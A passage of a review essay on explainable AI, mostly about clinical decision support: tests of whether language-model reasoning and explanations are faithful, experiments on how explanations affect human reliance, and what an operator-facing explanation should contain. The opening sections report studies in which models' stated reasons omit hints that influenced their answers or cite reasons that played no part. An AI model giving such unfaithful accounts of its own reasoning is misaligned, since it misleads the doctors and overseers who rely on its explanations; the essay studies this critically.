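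The part of the output a user sees matters more than the overall rate. In an approximate keyword count, Young found that the reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time and the final answer only about 28.6% of the time. For one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A doctor whose screen shows only the final answer would miss most of these mentions, though an auditor with access to the full reasoning could find them.

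*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on standard test questions with no planted hints. Models trained to reason at length were faithful more often, but not always.

In a hint test by Luo and colleagues, explanations from two fairly small models mentioned an influential hint only 22.5% and 12% of the time. They propose a remedy in which a second model removes from the question every fact that the explanation did not cite as a reason, and the first model answers again. This raised the correlation between what influenced the answer and what the explanation cited from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for the other. The method works by changing the answer to fit the explanation, which is ideal if the uncited fact is a job applicant's gender. But if the model used a patient's kidney transplant and failed to mention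 it, removing that fact will make the answer easier to explain and may make it worse.

### Removing the stated reasons

Researchers test for unsound explanations by removing a stated reason and checking whether the answer changes. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave six models 150 medical exam questions and had each model list the clinical concepts behind its answer. Removing a listed concept from the question changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. In Afolabi and colleagues' experiment, removing an individual reasoning step changed the answer about 10% of the time.

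These numbers make the explanations look worse than they are, because a reason can matter even if removing it doesn't change the answer. Suppose the alert in the Shapley example fires at any risk above 0.15. Without lactate the risk is 0.20, and without heart rate it is 0.30, so the alert fires either way. The test would count both reasons as irrelevant, even though together they raised the risk from 0.10 to 0.60. Clear cases tend to have several signs that support the same diagnosis. This could explain why Bolla and colleagues found that removing a concept changed correct answers less often than incorrect ones (21.2% against 39.8%), and why the rate was lower for easy questions. They suspect that the models took shortcuts and rationalised them afterwards, which also fits their data.

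*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that a changed answer does not by itself show that the original explanation was faithful either. The answer may have changed because deleting a sentence made the question confusing.

Removing all the stated reasons at once is a more informative test. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) did this with language models that decide whether patients are eligible for clinical trials. When a model rejected a patient, the experimenters edited the record so that none of its decisive reasons still applied. The models changed their decision in only 48.9% to 65.0% of cases, so a patient who corrected everything on the list would often have been rejected again. Another language model checked the edited records and may have made mistakes, but the objection about several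 signs pointing the same way applies much less here.

### Can the explanation predict the next answer?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reach a more favourable conclusion with a different test. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. If the explanation is that a patient's age was decisive, the observer should expect a different answer for a much younger patient.

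The test measures how much an explanation improves observers' predictions of a model's answers, as a share of the largest possible improvement. If observers predict 70% of answers correctly without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 10 of a possible 30 points, or 33%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, some involving patients with suspected heart disease, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that every observer predicted wrongly.

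The observers were other language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that explanations helped people too, though how much depended strongly on the test cases.

Most of the gain seems to come from having any sensible account of the answer, and only a few percentage points from the model's access to its own workings. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the substitute worked nearly as well. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes.

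Mayne and colleagues also argue that planted hints are becoming less useful as a test because newer models follow them less often. The commercial models that Afolabi and colleagues tested still followed most of them. When Luo and colleagues applied the prediction test to questions on which a hint had changed the answer, the original explanations made predictions worse for one model and did not measurably improve them for the other. Written explanations may therefore be informative on average but fail when something improper has influenced the answer.

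### Sources that the user can open

Some systems search a collection of documents and attach citations to their recommendations. A citation is easier to check than a reason. If the sepsis software cites a guideline that recommends antibiotics within an hour when sepsis is probable, the doctor can read the passage. She will learn whether the source supports the advice, but not whether sepsis is probable in this patient or whether the software would have made the same recommendation without the source.

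*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) measured that dependence in software that reviews money-laundering alerts. The experimenters removed a piece of evidence and checked whether the explanation and its citations changed appropriately. A system that only retrieved documents scored 0.57, and one that also tested its explanations against altered cases scored 0.76, so even the second did not always depend on what it cited. A genuine citation still helps the doctor, because she can use the evidence to judge the recommendation, however the software arrived at it.

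### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models that people can interpret from the start, rather than try to explain opaque ones, which is likely to perpetuate bad practice. The findings on attribution and written reasons support her. An explanation simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere, since otherwise it could replace the model, whereas an interpretable model needs no separate explanation that could misdescribe it.

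*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, questions whether high-stakes decisions ever need an opaque model and says that most developers do not try to build a readable one. The usual reply is that readable models are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee say that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets, and the study of predictions in intensive care reports that machine-learned models often beat the classical severity scores. The comparison with severity scores is not quite fair to Rudin, because those are older tools and she wants developers to fit a new readable model to the same data. Developers would have to test for each task whether that model is as accurate as the opaque one. Readable models are harder to build for images, because a single pixel means nothing to a reader, but *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an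 image model built to be interpretable, whose heat maps did change when the researchers scrambled its weights.

Users may also be able to read a system's final step without seeing what led to it. The trial-matching study proposes a system that applies explicit rules, so that its reasons always match its decision. But those reasons can be false if the software first mistranslates the patient's record. If it reads "no history of heart failure" as heart failure, it will reject the patient for a condition she doesn't have, and the reason it gives will still match how it decided. Luo and colleagues raise a related problem with language models that write a short program to calculate their answer. Anyone can read the program, but something unstated may have influenced which program the model wrote.

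Readers can also misunderstand a fully transparent model. The researchers who read the pneumonia model knew enough medicine to distrust what it had learned about asthma. A less experienced reader might have concluded that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

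## Do explanations lead users to better decisions?

Explanations sometimes lead users to better decisions, but often only because users agree with the system more. In many experiments, explanations increased agreement whether the system was right or wrong. If the system is usually right, this produces more correct decisions, even when users are no better at noticing its mistakes. In a few experiments, explanations did help people catch mistakes, probably by making them easy to see.

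### Three measures

Joint accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct when a person decides with the system's advice. Researchers also need to know what share of the correct advice the person followed and what share of the wrong advice they overrode. Appropriate reliance requires doing well on both.

When there are only two options, anyone who overrides wrong advice makes the correct decision. Joint accuracy is then:

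$$A = p\,f + (1-p)\,o$$

Here *p* is the share of cases in which the system is right, *f* is the share of correct advice that users follow, and *o* is the share of wrong advice that they override.

Suppose explanations raise the share of correct advice that users follow from 90% to 95%, but lower the share of wrong advice they override from 40% to 30% (the figures are invented).

| System is right in | Without explanations | With explanations |
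|---|---|---|
| 80% of cases | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% | 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 30% = 82% |
| 60% of cases | 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70% | 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 30% = 69% |

The explanations change users' behaviour in the same way in both rows, but they improve decisions only with the more accurate system. They raise users' accuracy by five percentage points when the advice is correct and lower it by ten when it is wrong, so they make decisions worse overall whenever the system is right less than two-thirds of the time. A hospital that measured only joint accuracy might see the rise to 82% without noticing that its doctors now accept 70% of the software's errors, up from 60%. It would discover the problem if the software became less accurate, or if it was already much less accurate for one group of patients.

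Joint accuracy also counts every mistake equally, which may not suit a hospital. If only 38% of alerts were right, as with TREWS, explanations would lower doctors' accuracy from 59% to about 55% at the rates in the example. But doctors would also dismiss only 5% of true sepsis alerts instead of 10%, and a hospital might accept some unnecessary antibiotics in exchange.

When a decision has more than two options, a person can reject wrong advice and still choose a wrong answer. Some researchers therefore count an override as a success only if the person then chooses the correct answer.

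Another complication is that someone who follows correct advice might have reached the same answer alone. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, researchers had people answer before seeing the advice, then let them change their answers. This let the researchers count how often people switched from a wrong answer to correct advice, and how often they kept a correct answer when the advice was wrong. The method is sound, but it may overstate how well people judge advice in practice, because some users, such as a doctor just woken by an alert, see the advice before they have formed an answer of their own.

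### Why trust is a poor substitute

Asking people how much they trust a system is much easier than recording what they do with its advice. But Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with her, and that someone who distrusts a system may have to rely on it anyway.

Explanations can make users more confident without making them more accurate. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked students to solve visual puzzles with AI advice. When the students read an explanation of the advice, their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

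The same researchers also collected trust ratings in an experiment with logic questions. Participants who saw the system's probabilities rated their trust at 4.00 and answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, while those who saw expert explanations rated it at 3.80 and answered 55.5% correctly. The group with the highest trust rating had the highest accuracy, but the differences in trust between groups were not statistically significant, so the ratings would have given little basis for choosing a design.

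Users can give higher ratings to designs that help them less. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues with designs that pushed people to think harder, for example by making them wait for the explanation. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

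### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in the early studies where explanations seemed to improve decisions, the AI was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would therefore have improved their decisions. In a study of predicting low blood oxygen, for example, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, people scored 0.66 alone and 0.78 with an AI that gave explanations, while the AI alone scored 0.81.

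Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Most participants received the AI's recommendation with a confidence score, and some also received an explanation. The explanation highlighted influential words or a telling phrase in the reviews, and for logic questions it was a short argument written by one of the researchers.

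The AI's advice made people more accurate, but explanations did not significantly add to that gain. On beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the AI alone was 84%. Together they reached 89% with only a confidence score and 88% with highlights supporting the AI's answer. The highlights made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For example, a reader who saw a cheerful opening sentence highlighted could stop there and miss the complaint at the end.

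Bansal and colleagues then tried highlighting evidence for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but doubting it helped only when they could find the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

Later reviews of the evidence were also discouraging. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on AI assistance in general. According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, they found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues looked at explanations in particular. It found that AI assistance improved performance, but that adding explanations to the recommendations did not improve it further.

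### Combined and separate advice

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each participant saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Three car experts determined the correct answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time.

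Half of the participants saw only the model's combined advice. The other half also saw separate advice based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone. Within each half, some participants received a short written explanation with each piece of advice. The table shows the share of correct decisions in each group. The researchers call this share appropriate reliance, but with only two possible answers, it is the same as joint accuracy.

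| Advice shown | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Combined only | 61.8% | 63.9% |
| Combined and separate | 63.1% | 66.9% |

Explanations added 2.1 points for people who saw only combined advice and 3.8 points for those who also saw separate advice. The smaller gain could easily be due to chance. The overall effect was statistically significant, but the researchers tested only for an improvement. A test that also allowed for harm would have put the result right at the usual threshold.

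The gain came from participants following correct advice more often, in 74.6% of cases with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The data are roughly compatible with an override rate anywhere from 32% to 44% when explanations are given. The experiment gives no sign that explanations helped participants find errors, though it does not establish that explanations made them miss more.

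The separate advice did more obvious harm. With it, people followed correct advice more often (74.7% of the time, up from 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%). Both changes were statistically significant. The harm arose when the advice from the photographs matched the advice from the specifications. In those cases, people who could see the match overrode 25.0% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% for people who could not.

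People were wrong to be reassured when the two assessments agreed, because the researchers had kept the advice equally accurate whether or not the assessments matched. Both assessments came from the same model and could share its mistakes. When the assessments conflicted, seeing the conflict made almost no difference to what people did. The explanations did not help them interpret it either, because each separate explanation covered only its own evidence and the researchers had barred the combined explanation from mentioning any conflict.

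Even the group with the most information got only 66.9% of decisions right. Someone who accepted every recommendation without looking at the cars would have got 75%.

### Trained tutors

Most of these participants had no professional experience of the task. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, which meant praising something specific and crediting effort over ability. GPT-4 supplied advice that was right 80% of the time. Participants saw the advice alone, with written reasons, with highlighted words, or with both.

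Written reasons led the tutors to follow correct advice more often (84.4% of the time, up from 79.4%) but to override wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 34.0%). The online participants' rates changed in the same directions but by less, and both changes were statistically significant across the whole sample. The tutors' accuracy rose only from 70.3% to 72.6%, and Chen and colleagues found that neither kind of explanation significantly affected accuracy.

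These figures are close to those in the invented example. If the tutors' two rates stayed the same, written reasons would lower their accuracy whenever the advice was right less than about 64% of the time.

Tutors also took longer with written reasons, averaging 10.3 seconds per case, compared with 5.9 seconds with the advice alone. They took just as long with highlighting, which had no significant effect on either kind of reliance.

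The tutors caught fewer errors when they read the basis of each recommendation. This raises doubts about rules that rely on a professional's review as a safeguard, such as the American exemption from medical device regulation.

### Separating the answer from the reasons

People usually receive a recommendation and its explanation together, which makes it hard to tell which one influenced them. Cohen and colleagues showed the two separately to 27 master's students, who solved puzzles by choosing which of eight images completed a pattern. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their own answer after each step. The explanation was either a paragraph from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map from a specialised image model.

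Students averaged 37.0% accuracy on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Comparing only the first and last figures would hide that the answer produced the entire gain of nearly 12 points. When the AI was wrong, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation. With only 27 students, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

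The researchers then gave harder puzzles to 100 students, in five groups of 20, with advice that was right 60% of the time. Students without advice got 24.6% right. The four groups with advice got between 53.5% and 60.5% right and did not differ significantly, whether they saw the answer alone or with an explanation, a heat map or the model's probabilities. Students who saw written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities, although the differences between groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

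An experiment with logic questions from the LSAT produced a very different result. The 80 students in it received advice from ChatGPT-5 that was again right 60% of the time. Those who saw only the model's answer got 48.5% of the questions right, while those who also read its explanation got 72.5%. The students who read explanations followed more of the correct advice (89.2% against 62.5%) and corrected more of the errors (47.5% against 27.5%). They did much better than the AI did alone, which participants in the used-car and tutoring experiments never did.

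The gain in accuracy is large, but each group again had only 20 students. The paper also reports identical test statistics for the differences in accuracy and in error correction. One of the two may be a copying mistake, so the improvement in error correction is less certain than that in accuracy. Even with explanations, students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

### The cost of checking

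Vasconcelos and colleagues offer a theory of when explanations help. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of being right, often without realising it. Accepting the advice takes no effort, so people will check it only if checking is easy enough or the stakes are high enough.

For example, a doctor might believe that the software is wrong one time in five and be willing to spend up to 30 minutes to avoid a mistake. A check that always reveals an error would then be worth up to 6 minutes of her time.

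| Time to check without an explanation | Time to check with one | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 3 minutes | Starts checking, and catches errors she would have missed |
| 20 minutes | 15 minutes | Accepts the advice unchecked either way |
| 4 minutes | 1 minute | Checks either way, and saves 3 minutes |

The explanation prevents mistakes only in the first row. An experiment on either of the other two cases would show no effect on accuracy, even if participants understood the explanation perfectly.

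Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory in five studies with 731 participants, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, which was right 80% of the time, suggested an exit and highlighted a path to it as an explanation. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not change how often people accepted a wrong exit, but in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, it reduced how often they did. Further studies supported other parts of the theory. Explanations that were easier to check reduced such errors more, and people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money. People also valued explanations more when the maze was harder.

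The researchers had expected the path to help in medium mazes too, but it did not. The theory implies that an explanation becomes useful once a task is difficult enough, but it does not predict how difficult the task must be.

A highlighted path is also an unusually good explanation, because anyone can follow it to the end and see whether the exit is right without knowing anything about the AI. Doctors seldom get an explanation they can check this way. A doctor can confirm every measurement listed as a reason for a sepsis alert and still not know whether the patient has sepsis. The researchers also made sure that every wrong suggestion came with a visible fault, whereas a real system may give a plausible reason that played no part in its answer.

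### Why the results conflict

The table compares the experiments that reported both kinds of reliance. Each cell gives the figure without written explanations, then the figure with them. For the logic questions, an override counts only if the student chose the right answer.

| Task | System right | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used-car prices | 75% | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% | 62.5% → 65.4% |
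| Judging praise, trained tutors | 80% | 79.4% → 84.4% | 34.0% → 25.0% | 70.3% → 72.6% |
| Judging praise, online participants | 80% | 86.6% → 88.5% | 24.5% → 20.3% | 74.2% → 74.8% |
| Logic questions | 60% | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% | 48.5% → 72.5% |

The type of task cannot fully explain why written explanations help in some studies and not in others. Cohen and colleagues suggest that such explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones because the reader does not have to translate words into shapes, and their own experiments fit this. But Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions, and their explanations did not help. When Cohen and colleagues gave those explanations to a separate group of students, the group got 55.5% right, compared with 72.5% for the group that read ChatGPT-5's explanations of the same questions.

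The difference may come from how the explanations were written. Bansal and colleagues kept theirs to about two sentences and argued for each wrong option in the same tone as for the right one, which makes errors hard to spot. ChatGPT-5's arguments for wrong answers may have contained gaps that a careful student could notice, but nobody has tested whether this explains the difference.

The tutors, who as experts might be expected to use explanations to find errors that novices miss, were mainly more reluctant than the online participants to agree with the AI. They overrode more wrong advice, but also more correct advice. They were no better at the task without AI either, with 69.6% correct against 71.4% for the online participants. Their training had apparently made them more independent of the software, but not more skilled at this particular judgement.

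Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than professional status. In the used-car experiment, people who were more familiar with car prices overrode wrong advice more often. On one of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's errors were on reviews that people found easy to judge unaided, so they may have noticed the mistakes and become more careful with the AI.

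These results do not show how a specialist would respond on a ward. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed relied on novices, and about a third used a simulated AI. A crowd worker judging beer reviews knows much less than a doctor and has much less at stake. But expertise does not guarantee good decisions, as the experiment with radiologists and mammograms showed.

Haste does not explain why participants in these experiments missed errors despite being given explanations. Chen and colleagues found that written reasons made participants slower and also more likely to accept wrong advice. In the used-car experiment, every participant had to spend at least 20 seconds on each listing. Haste could still matter in practice, and Chen and colleagues wonder whether an overworked teacher would read the reasons at all.

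Buçinca and colleagues tested designs meant to make people think harder. These designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice, but also of correct advice.

The account that best fits the evidence is that explanations help when they let the user verify the answer. A user can follow a path through a maze to check whether the exit is right. In a logic question, all the premises are on the page, so a student can test each step of an argument against them. A used-car buyer can confirm that a car has high mileage, but this does not tell him what the car is worth. With praise, even the two senior tutors who helped set the correct answers disagreed about some cases, so a written reason could hardly prove who was right.

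The highlights in the beer reviews are another example of an explanation that makes it easier to agree with the AI without making it easier to check its answer. They helped readers find support for the answer, but readers still had to read the rest of the review to find out whether it was wrong.

The visual puzzles are harder to reconcile with the theory. A student could in principle test a written rule against the images, just as she could test a logical argument, but the explanations did not help. Vasconcelos and colleagues might reply that applying the rule took about as much effort as solving the puzzle. This is plausible, since they found a similar problem with mazes when they gave the path as a list of directions instead of a highlighted line. But a defender of the theory could say the same about almost any explanation that failed, and only the maze studies deliberately varied how hard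 an explanation was to check. In a stronger test, researchers would first rate explanations for ease of checking, then predict which ones will help users catch errors.

Until someone runs that test with clinicians, the evidence gives little support to the explanations they are most likely to see. Raees and Papangelis classify explanations based on influential features or similar cases as having no effect on appropriate reliance.

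## What should an explanation contain to be useful to an operator?

An explanation is useful to an operator if she can check it in the time she has and if what she finds could change what she does. She can usually accept a recommendation, reject it, or find out more before deciding. The duty doctor on the surgical ward, for example, can start antibiotics, dismiss the alert, or examine the patient and order a test. If a piece of information could not change which of these she chooses, the developer should leave it off the screen.

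This rules out telling the doctor how many hospitals the model's training data came from, because the number won't change what she does at three in the morning. It also rules out some true reasons for the risk score. If the patient's age raised the score slightly, the doctor can confirm the age, but she already knew it and it gives her no reason to treat or to wait.

### What the doctor can check

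The table lists six kinds of content that could change her choice, each with an invented example for the woman on the surgical ward.

| Content | Example | What the doctor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive facts, with links to the record | Lactate rose from 1.8 to 3.6 in six hours | Whether the result is recent and reliable |
| Missing or unusual inputs | No haemoglobin result since the operation | Whether she knows, or can find out, something the software lacked |
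| The best alternative, and why it ranked lower | Bleeding ranked lower because the last haemoglobin was normal | Whether that reason still holds |
| What would change the recommendation | A sharp fall in haemoglobin would put bleeding first | Which test to order |
| Accuracy in similar cases | After bowel surgery, 25 of the last 100 alerts were sepsis | How sceptical to be at the outset |
| Known limits | The software does not read drain output | Where to look for herself |

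A link to the record lets the doctor check a result without searching the chart, which she might not bother to do. If she opens the lactate result and sees that the laboratory marked the sample as damaged, she can repeat the test before acting on the result.

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on unusual inputs and alternatives. In the study, 25 doctors training as intensive-care specialists thought aloud while deciding how to treat four complicated sepsis patients, three of them with help from an AI system. Each doctor saw some combination of eight kinds of information, and the combinations varied between doctors. When the system listed the features that a patient shared with similar cases, which is close to an ordinary feature explanation, the researchers saw no effect on anyone's reasoning.

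Features that made a patient unusual had more influence. For one woman, the system flagged a history of heart-valve disease, a reason to limit fluids, but a recent scan described in her notes showed no valve disease. Four of the five doctors who saw the flag went back through her record to resolve the contradiction and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors who considered her case without the system decided to give more than a litre.

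Simply naming a treatment also changed plans. One man needed more and more oxygen, possibly because he had too much fluid. Of the 19 doctors whose screens mentioned diuretics, which remove fluid, 12 considered them and nine chose them. Only one of the six doctors without the system considered them. The study shows what influenced the doctors but not whether their decisions improved, because nobody could tell whether the patients would have done better. Naming a poor option might influence doctors just as much, which is a reason to also show the evidence against an alternative.

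Knowing what would change the recommendation helps a doctor who wants to find out more. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents SepsisLab, a prototype built around this idea. It ranks the five missing laboratory tests that would most reduce the uncertainty of its prediction. Before ordering a test, the doctor can see how the result might shift the patient's predicted risk over the next four hours. But the test that most reduces the model's uncertainty may not be the one she needs. If she is unsure whether the patient has sepsis or is bleeding, a model that estimates only sepsis may rank a haemoglobin test low.

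Accuracy in similar cases helps an operator decide whether to rely on the software at all. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that people should follow advice when the adviser is more likely than they are to be right, even if the advice turns out to be wrong. If two loan applicants look identical on paper but only one repays, no loan officer could have known to follow the same advice for one and reject it for the other. By this standard, the duty doctor needs to know how often alerts are right for patients like this one. The hospital-wide average could mislead her, but a figure from a dozen patients could too, so the screen should also show how many cases the figure comes from.

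The screen should show a known limit of the software only when it applies to the patient. For example, a warning that the software ignores drain output is useful after surgery, but not on a ward where nobody has a drain. A permanent list of 20 limitations would probably go unread, just as few clinicians reportedly opened the source attributes.

### Why sepsis and not a bleed?

The computer scientist Tim Miller surveyed more than 250 papers on how people explain things, according to *Contrastive Explanation* (2018). His review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), concludes that explanations are contrastive, selected and social. People ask why one event happened instead of some other event, which Miller calls the foil. They rarely expect the complete cause, so the explainer selects part of it based on what they think the listener already believes. Miller also found that statistics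 make unsatisfying explanations unless a cause accompanies them, which counts against an alert that says only "Estimated probability of sepsis: 72%".

Explaining is easier when the question is why one thing happened rather than another. *Explainable AI* (2017) credits Lipton with the point that someone answering such a question needs to know only how the two cases differ, not everything that caused the event. If the duty doctor asks why the software flags sepsis rather than a bleed, a temperature of 39°C would be a better answer than a fast pulse, which both conditions cause.

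A list of feature weights is often based on the wrong comparison. SHAP, for example, typically compares the patient with a baseline drawn from other patients, so lactate and pulse may rank highest even though neither helps much to distinguish sepsis from bleeding.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that Ruben doubts whether causal explanations are always contrastive, and thinks that traditional theories of explanation could account for them if they were. A designer need not settle the question, because the comparison helps the doctor either way. But the software has to guess the foil. The doctor may be wondering about bleeding while the screen explains why the alert fired rather than not firing. She could pick the foil from a short menu, but that takes time.

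Selecting only a few reasons also has a drawback, because it can hide evidence that the operator needs. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) notes that more comprehensive explanations tend to reduce bias. If a screen shows a doctor only the two strongest reasons for suspecting sepsis, she cannot weigh the evidence against it.

### Evidence for and against

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) later made a similar complaint about contrastive explanations. He objects that they only persuade, because they argue for the recommendation and against every alternative. He proposes "evaluative AI", which does not necessarily recommend anything. The user chooses a hypothesis, the software shows the evidence for and against it, and the user can then try another.

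His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor can open any of them to see the evidence for and against it. For basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.

Miller supports the proposal with Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. The trainees who made the best decisions settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. Those who stuck to their first idea did badly, and those who kept every option open did not do much better.

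Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, put the proposal into practice with a measure called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and a finding *x*, the formula is:

$$\text{woe}(h \mid x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \bar{h})}$$

The top of the fraction is the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true, and the bottom is its probability if the hypothesis is false. The finding supports the hypothesis if the weight is positive, counts against it if the weight is negative, and makes no difference if the weight is zero.

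Suppose the woman on the surgical ward has either sepsis or a bleed, and the doctor considers them equally likely before looking at the evidence. The figures are invented. The logarithms are base 2, so each point doubles or halves the odds.

| Finding | Share of sepsis patients with it | Share of bleeding patients with it | Weight for sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pulse | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| High temperature | 60% | 15% | +2 |
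| Sharp fall in haemoglobin | 10% | 80% | −3 |

The total is −1, so bleeding is twice as likely as sepsis. The fast pulse adds nothing to the total, though it might rank high in a list of reasons for the alert. Adding the weights assumes that the findings are independent of one another in patients with the same diagnosis, which is often untrue.

The doctor can dispute any line of the table. She might disregard the temperature if she thinks the operation explains it. Le and colleagues allow for this by letting users scale a finding's weight by how important they judge it to be, down to zero.

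In a test of the approach, people without special expertise judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence on all three prices, also without the prediction. The third group made the most accurate decisions. Its members agreed with the model less often than the first group did when the model was wrong, but also slightly less often when it was right.

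In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, with help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation were no more accurate than those who simply received one, and they took longer, at an average of 48.5 seconds compared with 28.9.

People who received recommendations needed less evidence before they would say that a theme was present, while those who only explored the evidence kept roughly the same standard as people without AI. Knowing more about the task did not prevent the shift. Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias and warn that it could lead a forensic analyst to accuse the wrong suspect. But a lower standard is sometimes acceptable, since a hospital may prefer giving some unnecessary antibiotics to missing cases of sepsis.

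Miller intends evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions that leave the user time to explore. He concedes that it will probably take more mental effort, and that people may ignore the evidence just as they ignore recommendations. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) also considers it better suited to experts who have time. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026), Yin, Miller and colleagues suggest building it on formal models of argument, but they offer a research agenda rather than a tested system.

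In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians 12 simulated trauma cases and limited time to decide whether each patient needed a life-saving treatment, such as a blood transfusion. The clinicians were more likely to decide correctly with an AI summary of the patient's information and a recommendation than with no AI support, although some of the recommendations were wrong. With the summary alone, they did not do significantly better than with no support. But they also did not do significantly worse than with the summary and recommendation together, so the experiment does not establish that adding the recommendation helped.

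A sepsis alert cannot fully follow Miller's proposal, because it is meant to interrupt a doctor who may not be thinking about sepsis and so has to raise the hypothesis itself. It can still show the evidence against sepsis and for a rival diagnosis.

### Advice that the user can verify

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the advice. They compare the best explanations, such as a highlighted path through a maze, to a class of computer science problems whose answers are slow to find but quick to check.

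They classified 29 tasks from published experiments and judged that the explanation allowed verification in five of them. In all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three a recommendation and a confidence score had been enough without an explanation.

Whether an explanation lets a user verify a recommendation depends on the question. A valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but a path to one of three exits does little to show which is nearest. Fok and Weld predict that an explanation would help with the second question only if it showed the shortest path to every exit. The duty doctor's question is more like the second. She can confirm that the patient's lactate has doubled, but she also needs the evidence for bleeding to judge whether sepsis best explains the rise.

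Fok and Weld already knew the results of the 29 tasks when they decided which explanations allowed verification, so the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Many decisions also involve advice that nobody can verify at the time, such as a prediction that a loan applicant will repay. Fok and Weld accept this and conclude that explanations can do little for such decisions.

That may be too pessimistic. If the loan officer sees that the model counted a debt the applicant has already paid off, he can ask for a new score even if he can't tell whether the applicant will repay the loan. Fok and Weld acknowledge that explanations sometimes expose a flaw like this, but they think it is rare, since a system can give a believable reason for a wrong answer. A system can also reach the right answer for a bad reason, so the officer who finds the old debt knows the score is unsound but still has to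 work out whether to lend.

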